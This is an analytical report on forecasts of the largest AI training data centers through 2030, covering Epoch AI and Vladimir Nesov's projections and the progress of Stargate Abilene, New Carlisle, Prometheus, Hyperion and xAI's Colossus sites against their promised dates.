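The 26 gigawatts for 2030 is not a serious forecast. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold a year, would put the largest site anywhere from 12 to 50 gigawatts. The known sites suggest a much smaller figure, since the three that Epoch AI expects to set records in 2028 are about half the size the trend predicts. When Epoch AI fitted a trend line whose slope could change, growth fell to 1.5-fold a year after the most recent record. Four years of growth at that rate from June 2026 would give just under 5 gigawatts.

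Epoch AI called this weak evidence of a slowdown, which is fair because it rests on only five projected sites. There is also reason to expect the projected sites to understate future capacity even if growth doesn't slow, because a very large site that could open in 2028 on a fast schedule may not have broken ground yet. A forecaster who used only the listed sites for 2029 and 2030 would be assuming that construction stops in 2028. However, Epoch AI said in June that it had reviewed every known site that could plausibly become the largest, including possible expansions, and concluded that growth in computing capacity was unlikely to speed up before the end of 2028.

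Epoch AI was more optimistic about computing capacity, which it expected to return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028. Hyperion would then have about 3.7 million H100e, within the normal range of variation around the trend line's value of about 5.3 million. This result depends on counting chips by their 8-bit performance. At 16-bit precision, Hyperion's assumed Rubin chips would equal only about 1.7 million H100s, and the site would fall far behind the trend in computing capacity as well as in power.

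### Starting from money and chips

After Nvidia's deal with OpenAI in September 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford at first expected a 10-gigawatt OpenAI cluster to be running around 2027 or 2028. Under the middle assumptions used earlier for 2e29 FLOP, such a cluster could perform 2.3e29 FLOP in 200 days, so the compute that Epoch AI had thought feasible by 2030 would have arrived about two years early.

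Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware and training, objected that the ten gigawatts would be spread across all of OpenAI's data centers, not concentrated in one cluster, and that OpenAI would need much of that capacity for experiments and for inference (running finished models for users). Wildeford then withdrew the prediction, saying it came from a confusion, and promised a more careful one. The original prediction had applied no discount to the announced capacity. It treated capacity for many sites as one cluster and assumed that all ten gigawatts would be ready soon after the first one.

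Nesov's forecast starts from the largest training system of each chip generation. The largest in 2022 had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips and drew 22 megawatts. The largest in 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and drew 150 megawatts, and Nesov expected the largest in 2026 to have 400,000 Blackwell chips and draw 900 megawatts. On these figures, power grows about sixfold every two years and computing speed about twelvefold. If power kept growing at that rate, the largest system in 2028 would draw more than 5 gigawatts.

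Cost grew at about the same rate as power. Nesov put the 2024 system at $4 billion to $5 billion and Abilene at $22 billion to $35 billion. Continuing that growth gives about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power also gives $150 billion for 5 gigawatts. Nesov considered $150 billion borderline plausible. At $900 billion, companies would have to pool their resources or stop scaling, unless AI were by then an enormous commercial success.

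Nesov's estimate of the 2030 cost is over four times the $200 billion in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, mainly because Nesov assumes that costs grow about 2.4-fold a year, while Pilz and colleagues assume 1.9-fold. Whether a lack of money stops the trend before 2030 depends a good deal on which rate is right. Nesov's rate is based on only two systems, while the 1.9-fold rate is based on dozens, many of them built before the AI boom.

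Nesov then used the announcements to lower the figure for 2028. Stargate's sites at that time totaled about 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. Nesov treated this as a soft upper bound on what OpenAI would build, because the buildout depended on the company's growth. A 5-gigawatt training system would use more than 70% of that capacity, leaving little for inference and experiments, and none of the sites was that large. Nesov concluded that the largest training systems of 2027 and 2028 would draw about 2 gigawatts.

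The upper bound soon looked too low as a limit on plans, because OpenAI had announced a total of 33 gigawatts by late October. The conclusion has held up better, since Fairwater is projected to have 2,263 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts of facility power. That is somewhat more than Nesov expected for 2028 but well below 5 gigawatts.

A company could still exceed these figures by training one model across several campuses. Nesov estimated that two sites working on a very large model would need between 4 and 70 pairs of optical fibers to exchange updates fast enough. Overland cables hold hundreds of pairs, so the obstacle would be arranging the connections in time. Nesov also argued that a company planning larger runs would want larger single sites, because these keep more training methods open, and inferred from the lack of such sites that no company had such plans.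 This argument seems weaker than the one about money, because a shortage of power at any one location would also lead companies to spread across several sites.

Nesov later pointed out that a new generation of chips takes about two years to become plentiful. Nvidia's first Blackwell rack systems came out in 2024, but companies built them at gigawatt scale only in 2026. On the same schedule, Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, would be available in bulk in late 2028 or 2029. This gives forecasters a reason to doubt that a 2030 campus will be filled with chips announced for 2029.

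Nesov's forecast assumes less power than *AI in 2030* but can imply similar training compute at low precision. Nesov estimated that 2 gigawatts of Rubin chips could perform about 8e28 4-bit operations in four months, or half as many at 8-bit precision. Nesov also expected computing per dollar to improve about 2.2-fold every two years. If spending on the largest system stayed flat from 2028 to 2030, a run in 2030 could reach about 1.8e29 FLOP in 4-bit or 9e28 in 8-bit, close to the 1e29 that *AI in 2030* projected with about 10 gigawatts. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same system would reach only about 2e28.

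## What Stargate, Rainier, Prometheus and Hyperion promised and what stood by late 2026

Forecasts based on company plans or lists of sites depend on campuses opening roughly when expected. By late 2026, enough of the expected dates had passed to test this. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta had announced about 18 gigawatts for Stargate, Rainier's Indiana site, Prometheus and Hyperion. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.3 gigawatts of that was running at the end of November 2026.

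That gives a realization rate (the share of announced capacity in operation by a given date) of 18%. This rate doesn't tell a forecaster much about delays, because most of the missing capacity either wasn't due yet or had no stated completion date. Measuring slippage, the time between the promised date and the actual opening, requires sites with firmer dates.

### A forecast for five sites

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month in which each of five sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power. It used permits and satellite images as well as company statements, so its dates should have been more reliable than announcements alone. Epoch marked Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, which it now calls Fairwater Atlanta, as borderline.

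Epoch AI gives its late-November 2026 readings in IT power. The table converts them using Epoch AI's default ratios of 1.2 for New Carlisle, which Amazon runs, and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. For Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, the table uses a range of 1.2 to 1.4 because Meta and Microsoft are very large operators but other developers built some or all of the buildings.

| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Facility power | Passed 1 GW | Slippage |
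|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.24 GW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.74 GW | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.76–0.89 GW | Still short; no growth projected | – |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.81–0.95 GW | Still short; projected for January to July 2027 | 8–14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.15 GW | November 2026 (estimate) | 4 months |

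No site met its date. All five should have passed one gigawatt by July, but by the end of that month only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had.

The forecast was more accurate for the five sites' combined capacity than for individual sites. It implied a total of at least 5 gigawatts by July. The sites had 4.2 to 4.4 gigawatts at the end of that month and 5.7 to 6.0 gigawatts by late November, because Colossus 2 grew well past one gigawatt while other sites lagged. For forecasting the industry's total compute, the dates were therefore at most about four months too early. The size of the largest training run depends more on individual sites, so the larger errors there matter more when forecasting it.

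The November readings also include about 540 megawatts that nobody had seen running, out of the five sites' 4,400 megawatts of IT power. This capacity is in twelve buildings whose opening dates Epoch AI calculated: the last two at New Carlisle, the last two at Abilene and eight at Prometheus. Abilene passes one gigawatt only if its last two buildings are open.

Fairwater Atlanta may have passed one gigawatt of facility power after all. It would have if its IT power were 1.4 times Epoch AI's estimate, which is within Epoch's normal range of error. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, lends some outside support to the date for New Carlisle. Its *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also has the site passing one gigawatt in March 2026. But Cleanview also relied on satellite images, and SemiAnalysis ranked the site only fourth, according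 to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

### Delays and revised estimates

A projected date or size can change because construction has changed or because only the estimate has. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log generated automatically from its dataset, sorts changes into "buildout progress" and "revisions", but these labels don't always match what happened on site. On 28 October 2026 the log listed nearly 200 extra megawatts at Abilene as a revision, although Oracle had reported the two buildings delivered seven weeks earlier. Four days later it listed another 206 megawatts as progress because a date Epoch AI had calculated in advance had arrived, although no company had reported the last two buildings open.

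On 30 October, Epoch AI cut the projected capacity of the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e, mainly because it now expects part of the site to use Blackwell chips instead of Rubin. It also now lists Meta as the likely user. The log shows no construction delay, but the cut matters for forecasts of late 2027 because Cedar Rapids had been the only known site due to pass 2.5 million H100e before 2028.

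Prometheus's shortfall reflects both a revised estimate and a real delay. In April 2026, on the advice of an industry expert, Epoch AI removed six buildings that it had wrongly assumed to hold AI chips. This lowered the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, a reduction of roughly 175 megawatts of IT power at the site's usual ratio. If those buildings had still been counted, Prometheus would have had about 850 megawatts of IT power by the end of November, or just over one gigawatt of facility power, but it would still have been about six months late.

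The delay at Prometheus came from waiting for electricity. Meta put many of the chips in weatherproof tents, which go up quickly, and planned to power each group of six tents from its own gas plant. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had had the computing power of 760,000 H100 chips since late May, and ranked it as the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for that date, which means the site was never the largest.

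An infrared drone video from 31 August shows that the tents were built faster than their power supply. At the southern gas plant, turbines with 69% of the plant's capacity were running, and the roof vents of four of the six tents were warm. Another twelve tents to the north looked finished but had no power. Epoch AI used the power plants' schedules to estimate that six of them would start on 30 November. The last six can't start until a third gas plant is ready, which is due in the third quarter of 2028, so a count of finished buildings in August 2026 would have included them almost two years early.

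Mark Zuckerberg had promised that Prometheus would come online in 2026 with more than one gigawatt. If he meant facility power, Meta will probably be a few months late. If he meant IT power, Epoch AI doesn't expect the site to reach that level until July 2028.

Fairwater Atlanta fell short of its original one-gigawatt forecast, probably mostly because the forecast was too high. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the opening of the last two buildings to mid-June, three months later than forecast, and puts the site's final size at 636 megawatts. Reaching one gigawatt of facility power would take a PUE of about 1.57, well above Epoch AI's defaults. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

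Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that connects the Georgia site to the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for joint training. In late 2026, the two sites together had about 1,005 megawatts of IT power and 1.2 million H100e, which is more computing capacity than Abilene but less than Colossus 2.

The delay at the Wisconsin campus is real. Microsoft says the first building opened on 16 April 2026, only about a month later than Epoch AI had expected. But Microsoft then changed the plan for the rest. Satellite images from September 2025 had shown a concrete foundation for a third large building. By May 2026 Microsoft was regrading the land for nine smaller ones, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Epoch AI allows two years from that point, which gives May 2028.

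### Abilene, building by building

Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings at the end of May 2024, about eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate. It started putting up the structures that September and announced a year later that both buildings were running, the fastest construction Cleanview had measured.

Epoch AI accepts that date only for Building 1. A satellite image from 26 September 2025 shows Building 1 finished but trucks and construction equipment still around Building 2. Epoch AI dates Building 2 to 24 December, the completion date in a state filing. If that's right, half of the 200 megawatts Crusoe announced arrived three months after the announcement.

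| Buildings | Operational | Total IT power | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 103 MW | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 206 MW | State filing and satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | 412 MW | One month after Oracle's April post |
| 5 and 6 | By 10 September 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's call with investors |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | 824 MW | Pace of earlier buildings |

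Buildings 3 and 4 fell behind schedule. Building permits gave March 2026 as their completion date, and both looked complete from above on 24 March, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported in mid-April that 0.6 gigawatts of facility power was in operation. On 23 April, the day after Oracle's post about 200 megawatts, Epoch AI halved its figure to 0.3 gigawatts and assumed that the two buildings would need another month.

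Even that date may have been too early. In June, Cleanview wrote that the buildings were still offline, citing a press release from Crusoe. Oracle said in September that six buildings had been delivered to the customer, so that month is the latest possible date. The buildings were therefore two to six months behind the dates in the permits.

Electricity may explain part of it. An existing substation could supply the first two buildings, but the rest of the campus needed a new one-gigawatt substation, which wasn't quite finished in January 2026. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that Crusoe also spent 13 months building a 360-megawatt gas plant on the site and finished it that month. It also cites reporting by The Information that power and cooling problems took the data center offline for days at a time during the first winter.

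The date for Buildings 7 and 8 is the least well supported. Epoch AI judged that Building 8 looked about the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September, so it added seven months, the time it then believed Building 3 had taken to open from that stage. Epoch AI now lists Building 3 as opening in late May, eight months after the September image, so the same reasoning would put Building 8 in the second half of November. On either date, the campus took about two and a half years from the first land clearing to the eighth building, although the first building took only 16 months.

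Oracle (2025) said in a September 2025 fact sheet that it expected the finished Abilene campus to give OpenAI the world's largest supercluster. By the time Epoch AI marked the campus complete, Colossus 2 had more computing capacity.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene long before the campus was finished. It had released the model by late April 2026, when only two buildings were running. Under the assumptions used earlier for the whole campus, a 100-day run on those two buildings would use about 7.7e26 FLOP, nearly 40 times GPT-4's training compute.

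### What OpenAI had "secured"

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already secured more than the 10 gigawatts it aimed to secure in the United States by 2029, including more than 3 gigawatts added in the previous 90 days. Abilene was the only American Stargate site in operation, with about 0.3 gigawatts of facility power, or 3% of the goal.

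Both statements can be true because "secured" capacity may not have been built yet. OpenAI didn't define the word, but its partners' statements suggest that it covers leases and similar agreements. In March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* (2026), Oracle answered reports of trouble at Abilene by posting that two buildings were operational and that it had completed the leasing for its wider 4.5-gigawatt commitment to OpenAI. Oracle was running about 200 megawatts at the time.

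Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August for a campus on the grounds of a former uranium plant in Ohio. The site is to have at least ten gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. Its first 800 megawatts of computing capacity is due in 2028, and construction will run through 2032. The lease could roughly double the capacity that OpenAI describes as secured, while adding less than a gigawatt by the end of 2028. Some of the rest will arrive too late for a training run in 2030.

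OpenAI had expected to finish signing deals for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, but even the signing probably took longer. If the company added just over 3 gigawatts between late January and late April 2026, its January total was below 10 unless its April total was above 13. OpenAI didn't publish the April total.

For a forecast of 2030, the secured figure works best as a rough upper limit on what OpenAI could run at those sites. It also shows that OpenAI's partners keep finding land and electricity, which Epoch AI considered uncertain in 2024.

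### The other Stargate sites

Epoch AI's corrected April survey, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), found activity at all seven American sites, with more than 9 gigawatts of facility power planned by 2029. Only Abilene was operating. The table combines the survey with later records for individual sites.

| Site | Planned facility power | Latest construction seen | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations, February 2026 | Late 2028 |
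| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Steel frames for three of ten buildings, April 2026 | November 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations for the first building, March 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Two buildings half roofed, July 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | First building framed and partly roofed, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
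| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared, February 2026 | Unknown |

The companies had reported these capacities on different bases. For example, Shackelford's developer gives 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI converted to about 2 gigawatts of facility power. Epoch AI used a high facility-to-IT ratio because Texas summers are hot and the site's cooling system doesn't evaporate water.

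About 8 gigawatts of data center capacity is projected to reach full size in the last quarter of 2028. Delays like those at Abilene would push much of that into 2029, which would still leave time for a training run in 2030, but an 18-month delay would not.

Some of the dates are more reliable than others. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* takes the Port Washington completion date from an environmental analysis filed for the site. The date in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* is a cautious guess. Earlier sites typically took two to two and a half years to go from land clearing to one gigawatt, which would point to about January 2028. Epoch AI added a year because it considers delays more likely than speedups.

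Epoch AI's forecast for the first building at Shackelford slipped by seven months between June and July 2026, but only a couple of those months came from a later construction date. In June, Epoch AI expected the building to be running by January 2027, presumably because the developer had promised to deliver it in late 2026. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* moved the date to August 2027. It took February 2027 as the end of construction, from a state filing, and added six months for installing and testing equipment. This allowance, which Epoch AI had apparently left out before, accounts for most of the change. It is reasonable but a little cautious, since Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked finished two to six months before they ran.

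Milam and Lordstown, the two sites that OpenAI is developing with SoftBank, have fallen furthest behind a company's own schedule. In September 2025 OpenAI said that they could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. Lordstown was due online in 2026, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank unveil 5 new Stargate AI data center sites*. As of February 2026, no large data center was under construction there, and the town has since banned future ones. Most of the site is a factory for AI servers.

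Epoch AI's projection for the New Mexico site, by contrast, has risen. It was 4.6 million H100e in April, and by September *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* put it at 5.1 million, even though state officials had blocked a gas pipeline to the site in March.

### Rainier

Amazon has kept closest to its plans, partly because it announced few dates. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described the New Carlisle campus as "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were operating. That description makes sense if Rainier means the nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips Amazon had promised, but not if it means the 2.2 gigawatts reportedly planned, since the seven buildings had 398 megawatts of IT power, or about 480 megawatts of facility power.

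According to the same article, Amazon began construction in September 2024 and had the seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI counts 16 months, from the first land clearing in February 2024 to operation in June 2025. Abilene's first building took about as long by that measure, but New Carlisle's seven buildings had almost four times as much IT power.

Amazon then kept adding buildings at New Carlisle, which had 11 by December 2025, 16 by March 2026 and 18 by October, when Epoch AI put its IT power at 1,037 megawatts. In March the site had 686,000 H100 equivalents, or around 1.1 million Trainium2 chips if each still counted as 0.6 H100 equivalents, as in October 2025. That is more than double the number Amazon had promised, reached within half a year.

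Epoch AI mostly dates New Carlisle's buildings by when their roofs were completed, usually assuming that a building is running about five months later. It allowed four more months for the last two. Amazon's chip count supported the date for the first seven buildings, but there was no such check for the rest.

Cleanview argues that Amazon passed OpenAI because New Carlisle relied on the power grid, while Crusoe tried to save time at Abilene with its own gas turbines. That may be part of the reason, but Colossus 2 also runs on gas turbines and passed one gigawatt months before Abilene, so the choice of power source can't explain the whole gap.

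Epoch AI expects the other 14 buildings to open in March 2028. They would bring the site to 1,925 megawatts of IT power and about 2.3 gigawatts of facility power, slightly more than the reported plan. The date assumes that foundations were visible in May 2026, but the same record describes the land as still bare in an image from 3 June. If the land was still bare then, the last buildings will probably open after March 2028.

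Anthropic's capacity from Amazon is also spread over several sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of two Amazon data centers in Mississippi. In June 2026 it put the Ridgeland site at 170,000 H100e and expected the other, in Madison County, to grow from 210,000 to 510,000 by September. If that expansion opened on time, New Carlisle and the two Mississippi sites had about 1.5 million H100e in total in late 2026, with a little over half at New Carlisle. Treating all three as one cluster would nearly double a forecaster's estimate of the largest training run Anthropic could do at a single Amazon campus.

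### Hyperion

Hyperion has the widest gap between announced plans and observed construction. Meta announced the Louisiana project in December 2024 and began clearing land that month. In July 2025 it planned 2 gigawatts by 2030 and 5 eventually. Louisiana Economic Development has since announced, in *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, an expansion to 5 gigawatts of IT capacity with five times the original investment. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that would need 6 to 7 gigawatts of facility power, which is more than Meta planned in 2025 if its 5-gigawatt figure meant facility power.

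No part of Hyperion was operating in late 2026. Satellite images from April showed the first two buildings with finished roofs and much of their cooling equipment, and at least two more under construction. Epoch AI projects 1,632 megawatts of IT power for January 2028, a third of the announced total, and has kept that date since its first forecast in November 2025. With a PUE of 1.2, this first phase would draw almost 2 gigawatts of facility power, so Meta is on course to meet its original promise about two years early.

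The best evidence for the remaining 3.4 gigawatts is the electricity that Meta has agreed to pay for. The first phase has three gas turbines with a combined 2.26 gigawatts. Meta and the utility Entergy have since agreed to build seven more gas plants, and Lockwood's *AI datacenters* puts their total capacity at 5.2 gigawatts. Together they would supply about 7.5 gigawatts, enough for a campus with 5 gigawatts of IT power. Meta covers the cost under a 20-year service agreement, which is a much firmer commitment than a post by its chief executive.

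Power plants don't prove that the data center will follow, though, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still saw no concrete evidence that this one site would reach 5 gigawatts. Plants without turbines already on order could also miss 2030, since lead times for the largest type of gas turbine have grown to as long as seven years, according to Cleanview. A cautious forecaster would count the 1.6 gigawatts under construction and treat the rest as possible but undated. At full size, the campus would supply about three quarters of the IT power needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run in the middle case.

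## How fast Colossus was built and whether other sites can match it

New Carlisle and Abilene took more than two years to go from the first land clearing to one gigawatt of facility power, and Hyperion will probably take three. xAI has built much faster in Memphis, first at Colossus 1 and then at Colossus 2. If other companies could match its pace, a two-gigawatt campus that breaks ground as late as 2028 could still train a model in 2030. Lists of sites already under construction would then leave out a lot of the capacity available for training that year.

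### The 122 days at Colossus 1

In early September 2024, Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips online. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote (quoted in Eliaçık, *Colossus*, 2024). xAI said on its website that others had told it to expect 24 months (reproduced in BOND, *Trends in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nvidia, which helped build the cluster, said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

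Musk didn't say when the 122 days began. Counting back from the weekend of the announcement gives about 1 May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site, which makes 131 days. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* dates the lease on the building to 22 March and the cluster's operation to July at the latest. The figure may originally have described an earlier milestone, since 22 July is exactly 122 days after the lease. But Epoch AI estimates that only about 25,000 chips were running as late as 11 August. Depending on the start date, the first 100,000 chips took four to five and a half months.

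xAI built Colossus very quickly, but it only had to convert an existing building, a closed Electrolux appliance factory of 785,000 square feet. Nvidia had already delivered some of the chips to Tesla, Musk's car company, according to Fortune (2024). xAI also brought in mobile gas generators starting in June 2024 rather than wait for the site's first 150-megawatt grid connection, which started in May 2025.

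xAI also built a fairly small amount of capacity in the 122 days. Epoch AI puts the first 100,000 chips at 139 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 195 megawatts of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. That is about a tenth of a 2-gigawatt campus and 4% of a 5-gigawatt one. xAI says it added the next 100,000 chips in 92 days, but Epoch AI dates them to February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000. The site reached 340 megawatts of IT power in July 2025, 15 months after work began.

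### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a better test because it is much larger. xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in late February 2025 and began clearing land beside it two days later. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what followed, mostly from its *Colossus 2*. Facility power is calculated at a PUE of 1.4.

| Date | Months since work began | IT power | Facility power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
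| 19 October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW | 0.33 GW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 13 | 490 MW | 0.69 GW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | 15.5 | 946 MW | 1.32 GW | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | 21 | 1,246 MW | 1.74 GW | 1,475,000 |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | 24 | 1,531 MW | 2.14 GW | 1,824,000 |

Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI had expected the site to reach one gigawatt of facility power in 12 months, the fastest of the five sites it forecast. The site took at most 15 and a half months. It was well past a gigawatt by mid-June, so it probably reached that level some weeks earlier. Linear interpolation between the April and June estimates gives a date of about 10 May, or a little over 14 months. The forecast was therefore two to four months too early. The site took longer to reach a full gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI still listed 946 megawatts on 6 November and raised its estimate to 1,246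 megawatts later that month.

In mid-January 2026, Musk called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster in the world and said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies. Epoch AI replied, in an exchange quoted by 3DTested, that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. Epoch AI said the site would probably reach a gigawatt in May.

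SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, later supported the lower estimate when it reported in its filing for a stock market listing that Colossus 1 and 2 together had about one gigawatt at the end of March. The 1.5 gigawatts due in April arrived sometime between June and November if Musk meant facility power. If he meant IT power, Epoch AI doesn't expect it until February 2027.

*SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* reports that the filing also gives 91 days as the time xAI took to bring the first cluster at Colossus 2 online, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. By Epoch AI's dates, that cluster came online 233 days after land clearing began, so the 91 days probably cover only installing equipment. The benchmark covers a whole new site, including the building, so the comparison exaggerates xAI's advantage.

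### How xAI saved time

Using existing buildings probably saved xAI the most time before the first chips ran. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis counted enough chillers for 200 megawatts within six months of the purchase, while Abilene took 15 months to reach the same point by their count. xAI later bought another warehouse a few hundred feet from the first, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Measured AI calls it Colossus 3, while Epoch AI appears to count it as part of Colossus 2.

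Connecting to the grid would have been the longest wait, but Colossus 2's computers have no grid supply. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, says connecting a large data center to the American grid takes four years or more, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. xAI instead bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven in July 2025 and installed gas turbines on trailers there. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that such turbines needed no air permit if they stayed on their trailers and left within 12 months. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and 59 in May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts.

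Turbines alone can't easily power a training cluster. Chips training the same model start and stop calculating together, so the cluster's power demand can jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, faster than a turbine can change its output. xAI therefore installed large Tesla batteries, which discharge when demand jumps and charge when it falls, giving the turbines a steadier load.

Musk's control of several companies helped with supplies and money. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mostly batteries, according to Electrek (2026). SpaceX then raised about $86 billion in its June 2026 listing and named AI computing as the first use for the money. xAI also owns its chips and planned both sites for its own models, though it has since leased much of the capacity to other AI companies. At Abilene, Crusoe puts up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and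 OpenAI uses them, so a change of plan may need all three companies to agree.

### What the speed cost

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that it was running the Southaven turbines without the required permits. An expert for the plaintiffs estimated that 57 of the turbines could emit about 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, several times the total permitted for the permanent plant meant to replace them. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

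The federal government tried to end the case, partly because the military uses models that run at the site. In October Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the suit but refused to let it dismiss the case on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). At the end of the month she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

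The ruling makes some of the capacity at Colossus 2 less secure than capacity powered by the grid. Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines in March 2026, but environmental groups have appealed, and xAI had installed none of those turbines by mid-May. The permanent plant would also be too small for the whole site. Epoch AI estimated in June that the temporary turbines, which total about 1.3 gigawatts, could support roughly 900 megawatts of IT power. At that ratio, the 1.2 gigawatts in the permit would support about 830 megawatts, two thirds of what Epoch AI thinks the site had in late November. xAI has ordered larger turbines, but it would need more permits to run them in Southaven.

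The effect on cost is harder to judge. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to pay about $2 billion for mobile turbines, and has committed another $925 million for turbines through 2029. Small turbines also burn more gas per unit of electricity than the large plants utilities prefer. Yet Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that a draft of the filing put the cost of Colossus 2's first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure presumably leaves out the chips and most of the power plant, since xAI rented many of the turbines.

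The chief executive of Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips. Cleanview gives $9 billion to $11 billion as typical for a building with a power supply. But Michael Thomas, Cleanview's chief executive, estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt each year, so opening a year early could cover the difference. High prices alone are therefore unlikely to stop others from copying xAI.

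### Whether other sites can match it

Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years for reaching a gigawatt dates from November 2025, when no site had yet done so. The lower end was its forecast for Colossus 2. If it were replaced with the time Colossus 2 actually took, the range would start at about 1.2 or 1.3 years.

Epoch AI measures build time from the first visible clearing or construction until at least one gigawatt of facility power is available, even if most of the campus is unfinished. For Colossus 2, this excludes the time another company spent building the warehouse. The table uses Epoch AI's dates for the sites, and its first three rows now mostly cover past events.

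| Site | Work began | First chips running | At least 1 GW of facility power | Months to first chips | Months to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (239 MW of IT power) | By June 2026 | 8 | 14–16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (398 MW) | March 2026 | 16 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (103 MW) | November 2026 (estimate) | 16 | 29 |
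| Hyperion | December 2024 | None yet | January 2028 (projected) | – | 37 |

Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt nine to eleven months sooner than New Carlisle, and it gained eight of those months before the first chips ran. New Carlisle then took nine months to reach a gigawatt and Colossus 2 took seven or eight, although Colossus 2 started from a lower capacity. Much of xAI's lead therefore came from a head start that a company can't repeat on empty land. Large campuses also outgrow their original buildings. xAI is now adding a third building at Colossus 2. It had half a roof in June 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to be finished in February 2027.

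Colossus 2 also shouldn't be treated as typical, because it was the quickest of the five sites that Epoch AI expected to reach a gigawatt in 2026, and two of the others still hadn't reached it by late November. A forecaster who applies xAI's build time to every new campus assumes that each developer will find a suitable building, enough spare turbines and a regulator willing to let them run. Colossus 2 does show that the first site wasn't a fluke, since xAI repeated the method there and the site now has more than three and a half times as much IT power as the first, but the same company built both sites in the same area.

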